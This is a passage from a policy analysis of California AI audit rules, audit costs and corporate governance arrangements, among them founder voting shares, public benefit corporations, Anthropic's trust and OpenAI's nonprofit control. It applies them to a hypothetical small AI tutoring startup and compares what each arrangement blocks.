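On 18 September Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which brings forward deadlines under both laws. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, instead of the start of 2028. It must also open the auditor register in 2027, although Mondaq gives the deadline as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

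The order also called for an expert group, which the governor announced on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Its members are Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They advised the state's Government Operations Agency on a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor presented in November.

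The report goes much further than the September laws. It recommends that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill. Auditors would test models throughout training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu, adds that auditors would give regulators unredacted findings. A regulator also received the results in Gujarat.

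CalMatters reports that the group also asked the state to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire their own. This resembles the Gujarat reform, though assignment by officials isn't necessarily random. The companies would apparently still pay for the audits, since the report proposes a surcharge on their audit fees to fund public computing.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to small developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Anadolu's account refers to major developers of advanced models. CalMatters notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk, not threats to children's safety and mental health. Even if the standards applied to Pellam, they might therefore not cover its most obvious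 danger. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

### What a small developer has to buy

California's September laws don't require an audit, and Illinois's frontier-AI law requires one only of large developers, so most small developers need an audit only if a customer's contract requires one.

Companion chatbots are a possible exception. California's SB 1119 provides for audits of these products, so whether the exception applies would depend largely on whether Pellam's tutor counts as a companion chatbot. If Pellam needed certain controls to comply with such a law, an audit of those controls would also fit AB 1405's definition, and from 2029 Pellam would have to use a registered auditor.

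According to DeepDelver, Delve first quoted a client $15,000 for SOC 2, came down to $13,000, and accepted $6,000 when the client threatened to use a competitor. For that price, Delve also included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the entire fee had gone to the test, it would have covered only $30 an hour, so a buyer might have wondered what kind of work they would get.

The $6,000 price does not include staff time. Each employee at DeepDelver's company spent about two hours on individual tasks, which would total 20 hours at Pellam, not counting time spent correcting the policies. Even so, the price is less than Pellam loses in a day. An honest SOC 2 audit usually costs more and takes more staff time, but if a school accepts either report, Pellam gains little commercially by choosing the honest audit.

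California's registration fees may raise the price of covered audits. In August 2025 the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) relayed an estimate that the programme in an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors shared that cost through their fees and each did 50 audits a year, it would add $1,000 to $2,000 to each audit. If each did only ten, it would add $5,000 to $10,000, which is significant for a firm of Pellam's size.

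Testing a model's behaviour can cost far more. The computing for METR's investigation cost $400,000, which equals nearly seven weeks of Pellam's losses and excludes the investigators' pay. Pellam's product is much simpler than a swarm of hacking agents and needs no testing on that scale. But its $80,000 of outside testing still costs over 13 times as much as Delve's final offer, and the schools have asked only for the data protection report.

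## Governance arrangements that keep safety decisions with the developer

A developer is independent of an investor or commercial partner if it can refuse their demands and survive. Suppose an investor wants a developer to release a feature before its engineers have fixed a fault. The developer can refuse if the investor has no vote or veto that would decide the matter, and if the company has enough cash, computing power and customers to continue without the investor. Founders who hold every vote control their company, but if it has only six weeks of cash left, it is not independent of an investor whose money it needs.

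A developer can be more independent of some outsiders than of others. Pellam could replace its auditor within weeks, but it would probably not survive losing both app stores.

Independence also does not guarantee good judgment. Founders with all the votes and ten years of cash might still release a dangerous feature because they stand to profit from it, which Weiss calls a conflict problem, or because they fail to notice the danger, which he calls a competence problem. Most arrangements available to founders only stop outsiders from overruling them, but steward trusts and nonprofit parents also put somebody above the founders.

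### Keeping the votes

Founder voting shares carry more votes than other shares. If each founder's share has ten votes and each investor's share has one, founders who own a fraction *f* of the company have this share of the votes:

$$\frac{10f}{10f + (1 - f)}$$

Pellam's founders would own 51% of the company after Series B and have 91% of the votes. They would keep a majority of the votes until their stake fell to an eleventh of the company, or about 9%. If Pellam sold a fifth of the company in every round, that would happen in the eleventh round.

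Extra votes don't cancel the vetoes and board seats that belong to the investors' class of shares, so founders have to negotiate those separately.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have a stronger arrangement. Together they own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that an entity they run together, Founder LLC, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the seven decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters.

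A company can also sell investors shares with no ordinary votes. Anthropic has a class of these, mainly for strategic partners. They generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so someone the founders did not choose may gain votes. If Pellam's cloud company held such shares, it could not vote against a delay, but it could still decline to renew Pellam's computing credits.

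### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Weiss explains that in Delaware, directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Pellam's directors could therefore delay the picture feature without much legal risk, and they could probably release it without much risk too.

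Pupils and schools could not enforce the duty, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over it. *Not for Private Gain*, a 2025 open letter from campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, called the duty "toothless in practice" and said that nobody was known to have sued over it in Delaware.

Weiss thinks ordinary companies protect cautious directors almost as well. Courts already give directors leeway, and venture funds rarely sue founders because other founders might then avoid them. A company can also ask investors to promise not to sue over its safety judgments, but courts enforce such promises only if they are narrow and reasonable, and never for deliberate breaches of duty.

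Few startups that raise money are public benefit corporations. Weiss cites a 2021 study in which Michael Dorff and colleagues counted 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, most of them by venture funds and other typical startup investors. Venture funds made about 50,000 investments in the same period, so the ratio is about 1.4%.

This figure does not show that investors avoid such companies, because it does not count the public benefit corporations that looked for money and failed to get it. If only 1% of the startups looking for money had this legal form, 1.4% of the investments would mean that they did better than average. The comparison is also rough, since the 707 include some investments by people other than venture funds. Both numbers cover every industry and end before the AI boom. They show that the form was unusual but did not make fundraising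 impossible, and they contain no information about safety.

### Anthropic's early investors

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a small AI company that found investors who shared its aims. Its first two rounds were far larger than usual, as Weiss shows with figures from Carta, a company that tracks startup shares:

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Typical (median) round at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
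| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | $11 million |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | $23 million |
| Series C, May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital, a venture fund | $25 million |

Anthropic's first two funding rounds came to $17.6 million for each of its 40 or so employees, while Pellam has $225,000 for each of its ten. Training large models uses up money quickly, but probably few companies of Anthropic's size were better able to turn down an investor.

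A company cannot count on keeping the investors it chose. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt later in 2022. When a shareholder goes bankrupt, its administrators normally sell its shares to repay creditors, whatever the buyer thinks about safety.

Anthropic's Series C was its first round led by a conventional venture fund, and Google, Salesforce and Zoom took part. The company adopted its Long-Term Benefit Trust at the same time. The timing suggests that the founders wanted a formal safeguard once they could no longer rely on their investors' convictions, although they may also have needed two years to design one.

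### How the trust works

The trust is a steward, a person or body that has no financial stake in a company but holds control rights to protect its public purpose. It is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than the named people an ordinary trust serves.

When the Series C round closed, Anthropic created a class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone. These shares let the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number was to rise with time and fundraising, and in any case to reach a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic also added a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill.

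According to Weiss, Anthropic's five trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company. The company picked the original trustees, who then elected their successors. Like the directors, the trustees must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people and the aim of developing AI responsibly. They also received vetoes over certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

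"Sufficiently large supermajorities" of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, an arrangement the company calls a failsafe. It protects the company against trustees who behave badly, but it also limits how far trustees can go against shareholders' financial interests.

Suppose Pellam had a similar trust, and changing it required 75% of the votes. After Series A, the founders would have 64% and the investors 36%, so neither group could abolish the trust alone. Together they could, and both might want to if the trustees had just blocked a profitable release. A supermajority rule protects trustees from one group of shareholders, but not when all the shareholders stand to gain from the same risk.

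### The trust in late 2026

Anthropic's trust is still the most developed example of a steward at an AI company, although Anthropic is no longer a small developer. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November.

Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The company had promised this majority by 2027.

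Accounts differ on how secure the majority is. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says simply that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a reposted news article, gives a more complicated version:

- The trust elects three directors directly.
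- Other shareholders elect three, and the founders have a majority of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

If this version is right, the trust needs the founders' agreement to fill the deciding seat, so it could outvote the founders' side on a safety question only with the help of a director whom their committee had accepted. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is putting its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require the members of such a committee to be independent directors, but they exempt companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic is exempt because of the trust's power over the board.

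The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts through the directors it elects. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade those directors or replace them, and the developer might release the model before new directors were in place.

Some trustees may have reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor and former judge, joined the trust in January 2026. He later stepped down to work for the company, according to Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a trustee who hoped for one would have the same reason to be agreeable as an auditor who hopes a client will hire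 her. A waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company would reduce the problem.

Anthropic's founders have also planned for their own departure. The Standard reports that once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so no single annual election can replace the whole board. Even if someone who did not share Anthropic's mission obtained the trust's shares, directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

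These arrangements restrict outsiders' votes much more than their informal leverage. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, including $69.8 billion within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could probably do without any one investor. Withdrawing its main models for a year would be much harder, because it would still have to pay its bills.

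Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet and three other chip companies were among the buyers when it sold another $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public offering. A year earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) described a deal in which Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing.

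Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. People who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim they were misled if the company was later cautious about a release. But Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar quoted by Head Topics, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Accounts of the share sale describe the trust's powers but give no example of trustees changing a test or a release.

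### Nonprofit control and capped returns at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledged donations. By 2019 it had decided it needed billions more for computing and staff, so it created a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. Most of the nonprofit's directors held no OpenAI shares. Even so, investors and staff forced the board to reinstate the chief executive it had fired in November 2023.

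OpenAI also capped returns. An investor's payout was

$$\text{payout} = \min(\text{cap},\ \text{share of the company's value})$$

and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Later investors reportedly had lower caps. OpenAI hoped that investors and employees with less to gain would put less pressure on the company to choose profit over safety.

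Weiss doubts this because many investors in AI startups want something other than a payout. According to figures he cites, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. The corporations' own share may have been smaller, since other investors took part in the same deals. In a separate survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial aims above strategic ones.

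He also shows how a cap on payouts can turn an investor against a safety feature. In his example, an investor owns half of a company worth $100 million. The feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. Without a cap, the feature raises the investor's average payout from $50 million to $52.5 million. With a cap of $50 million, the investor gets $50 million if the feature works and $45 million if it doesn't. The average falls to $47.5 million, so the investor would vote against the feature.

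The same cap would also give this investor a reason to oppose a reckless release. Suppose releasing early would add $5 million to the company's value but carry a 2% chance of destroying the original $100 million. An investor without a cap would gain $1.5 million on average, while one already at the cap would gain nothing from success and lose nearly $1 million on average. Caps near the expected payout make investors averse to all financial risk, so whether they help depends on whether the company's risky proposals are mostly safety features or mostly hasty releases.

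In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a large shareholding instead of control. Reuters reported that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing a profit cap within two years. AI researchers, former employees and others objected, and *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 so that the nonprofit would stay in control.

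The restructuring finished in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all its directors. The company says its shareholders all own ordinary stock that grows in value with its success. Weiss cautiously takes this to mean that the caps may be gone, and the news site Transformer reported that they were. The campaigners complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. The two attorneys general did not object to the final terms.

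This is good evidence that investors can change the arrangements meant to restrain them. If Reuters was right, they made their funding conditional on the change and apparently got most of what they wanted. But the episode doesn't show that any safety decision changed as a result. The nonprofit's control also survived after people with no money in the company fought for it. They could appeal to the attorneys general because charities have legal obligations that the state can enforce. Founders who had only promised to put safety first would have been free to change their minds.

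### Clauses that reserve safety decisions

A developer may be able to protect a particular decision without changing who controls the company. Delaware law now expressly lets a company sign a contract with its shareholders that requires a named person's consent before the company takes certain actions. Pellam could agree not to release a feature that had failed its tests unless an outside expert on child safety approved. The expert would not need to sit on the board or know anything about the company's finances.

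Such a clause restrains the founders as well as the investors. If Pellam's founders wanted to keep the decision themselves, the contract could instead say that testing, delay, restriction and withdrawal do not require any investor's consent. Weiss notes that directors still owe their usual legal duties, which could conflict with such a contract, and that courts have not yet settled how the new law applies in these cases.

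Contract clauses can protect money that an investor has already promised. For example, an investor might agree to pay Pellam a second $1 million if it reaches 20,000 subscribers by a set date, and to extend that deadline by up to six months if outside testers find a serious fault. Pellam could then fix the fault without losing the payment. Such a clause would not oblige the investor to join a later funding round, and the investor would probably want cheaper shares in return for giving up the option to withhold money.

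Suppliers could accept similar terms. A cloud company might promise not to cut off Pellam's computing because Pellam delayed a product, but an app store is unlikely to negotiate with a ten-person company.

### Money and suppliers that make refusal affordable

Other arrangements increase a developer's independence by giving it another source of funding. Grants give the funder no votes, but they may not last long. A $500,000 grant would cover two months of Pellam's losses. If a foundation instead paid the $80,000 for outside testing, an investor could no longer stop the tests by cutting the testing budget, though it could still complain about the delay. A developer can also become dependent on a foundation if it needs that foundation to renew its grants.

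Crowdfunding spreads ownership so widely that no single investor can threaten the company. If 4,000 people paid $250 each, Pellam would raise another $1 million, enough to cover four months of losses. But it couldn't turn to 4,000 small investors for emergency money, and many of them might have invested because they wanted the product soon.

Revenue is a company's best protection from investor influence. To cover its spending, Pellam would need to raise its subscription revenue from $40,000 a month to $290,000, or spend less. It would then stop being a small developer in the sense used here. It would also rely more on the schools and app stores that provided the revenue, and might be reluctant to switch off a popular character.

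A developer that uses several suppliers can more easily refuse any one of them. Suppose Pellam pays $4,000 a month to keep a working copy of its tutor with a second cloud company, so that it could move within days instead of spending four months and $120,000. Counting only the money, this $48,000 a year is worth paying if Pellam has at least a 40% chance of having to leave in any year. The arrangement may be worth more, because a supplier that knows Pellam can leave within days gains little by threatening it.

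App stores are harder to replace. Each store reaches phones that the other doesn't, so selling through both brings in more learners without giving Pellam a substitute for either.

### Other AI companies' structures

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says its business model means that "safety, security, and progress are all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Weiss thinks the company may have a structure like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The statement doesn't describe one, and patient investors or enough cash to last for years could also provide this protection. It would then weaken as the money ran out, unless the investors remained patient.

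Elon Musk formed xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Fan and Nguyen treat it, like OpenAI and Anthropic, as an example of an unusual structure, and raise concerns about Musk's conflicts of interest. A public purpose in the charter does little to restrain a founder who also runs other companies.

Funding doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its key staff. Thinking Machines Lab lost a co-founder to Meta soon after raising $2 billion. If the person who understands the safety tests leaves, the company may have the votes and cash to delay releasing a faulty model but nobody who can fix it.

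### Do stewards know enough?

Weiss mainly objects that stewards can't remove informal leverage, as his bargaining example shows. He also argues that stewards may make worse decisions than founders. A founder has worked on the technology for years, while an outside director sees it a few times a month and may mistake a harmless feature for a dangerous one.

Suppose Pellam considers 20 new features, four of which would harm learners. The founders recognise all four but release two anyway because they need the money. A steward would miss one harmful feature and block the other three, but would also block three safe ones by mistake. With the steward, Pellam would release one fewer harmful feature, but learners would lose three useful ones. Society is better off with the steward only if the harmful release does more damage than the three useful features do good.

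Weiss distinguishes technical skill, which helps a director judge how a system might behave, from policy skill, which helps a director judge how that behaviour would affect people. The balance needed depends on the product. A black-box system for choosing nuclear targets calls mostly for technical skill, since anyone can see how disastrous a failure would be. An app that picks songs calls more for policy skill, because its effects on culture are harder to understand than the app itself.

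Pellam's characters are closer to the songs. A child psychologist who can't code could read their conversations with distressed learners and see what was wrong. By Weiss's own reasoning, Pellam is a fairly good candidate for a steward, except that it badly needs its investors' money.

Founders can supply some of the knowledge a steward lacks. Weiss notes that the steward has no obvious reason to doubt founders who say their own product is dangerous. But when founders say it is safe, the steward can't tell whether they are right or just want to release it. The steward would then need outside testers, or staff who could report problems without going through the founders.

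Weiss suggests that professional stewards might one day each serve many startups, which would split the cost. If a steward charged each startup $10,000 a year, Pellam would pay slightly more than it loses in a day. But a steward with 20 paying clients would have some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor paid by the companies it audits.

### Does safety governance make money more expensive?

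Investors want control partly to protect their money. Weiss expects them to ask for a lower price if a steward could block the sale of the company, and says unfamiliar legal forms may put off a venture fund that meets dozens of startups for each one it backs. If Pellam raised $4 million at a valuation of $20 million, including the new money, it would sell 20% of the company. If investors valued it at only $16 million with a steward in place, it would have to sell 25%. Caps would also make its shares less attractive to engineers who could get ordinary stock elsewhere.

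Anthropic's share sale provides a partial answer. The company sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, even though buyers could not outvote the founders or the trust. But Weiss expects investors to accept unusual terms from a few celebrated companies and refuse them from ordinary ones. Pellam would be a much better test of his argument, and neither he nor his critics offer evidence on how a steward affects a typical AI startup's share price.

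In a summary of his paper for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss wonders whether these structures are better understood as public relations that advertises a commitment to safety without enforcing it. An advertised commitment may still have some effect, because employees, journalists and officials can hold a company to it, as the critics of OpenAI's restructuring did.

*Not for Private Gain* defends formal control more directly. It argues that a nonprofit needs the power to dismiss the business's executives and directors, a majority of independent members on its own board, and oversight by an attorney general. Weiss agrees that formal control matters, but thinks it's more important to ask whom the company can't do without. The two views are compatible, because a board needs formal power to delay a release however much cash the company has, but may not use that power if the company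 has none.

Fan and Nguyen want to reform the existing governance structures more than defend them. They describe these structures as full of conflicts and ask whether companies that build public aims into their governance neglect ordinary corporate governance. They propose that the law require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. If the requirement applied to every startup, a venture fund could not avoid it by investing in a competitor, which would partly answer Weiss's worry about the cost of capital.

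Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At Pellam, which might have three directors, a committee of two would be most of the board. Its members would have a clear duty to ask about the tests, but they would still have to worry about the next funding round.

### What each arrangement blocks

The table below applies these arrangements to Pellam. "Open" means an outsider could still use that channel to change a safety decision. The arrangements do little to limit outside influence through distribution, because app stores and payment firms set their own terms. A steward could help with audits by choosing the auditor and receiving the report.

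| Arrangement | Votes | Money | Computing | Distribution | Audits | Cost to a ten-person company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder voting shares | Mostly blocked; investors' vetoes remain | Open | Open | Open | Open | Legal fees, perhaps a lower share price |
| Non-voting investor shares | Blocked, unless the contract adds vetoes | Open | Open | Open | Open | Fewer willing investors |
| Public benefit corporation | Open, but directors have more legal cover | Open | Open | Open | Open | Some legal work and explaining to investors |
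| Steward trust | Blocked if stewards choose most directors | Open | Open | Open | Partly blocked if stewards choose the auditor | Stewards' fees, slower decisions, dearer capital |
| Nonprofit control | Blocked | Open | Open | Open | Partly blocked if the nonprofit chooses the auditor | A second board and a harder search for investors |
| Capped returns | Open | Partly blocked for purely financial investors | Open | Open | Open | Far fewer venture investors, less attractive shares for staff |
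| Investors with shared aims | Partly blocked while they stay | Partly blocked while they can pay | Open | Open | Open | A longer search for money |
| Grants | Blocked for that money | Partly blocked until renewal | Open | Open | Partly blocked if the grant pays for testing | Time spent on applications |
| Revenue | Blocked if it replaces investors | Blocked once it covers costs | Open | Open, with more reliance on customers | Open | Slower growth or a smaller team |
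| Crowdfunding | Partly blocked, as votes are widely spread | Partly blocked until the cash runs out | Open | Open | Open | A public campaign and thousands of shareholders |
| Several suppliers | Open | Open | Mostly blocked | Partly blocked where substitutes exist | Open, with a risk of choosing the most lenient | About $4,000 a month for a second cloud company |
| Reserved safety decisions | Blocked for the listed decisions | Blocked only for money already promised | Partly blocked if the supplier agrees | Open | Open | Legal fees and concessions on other terms |
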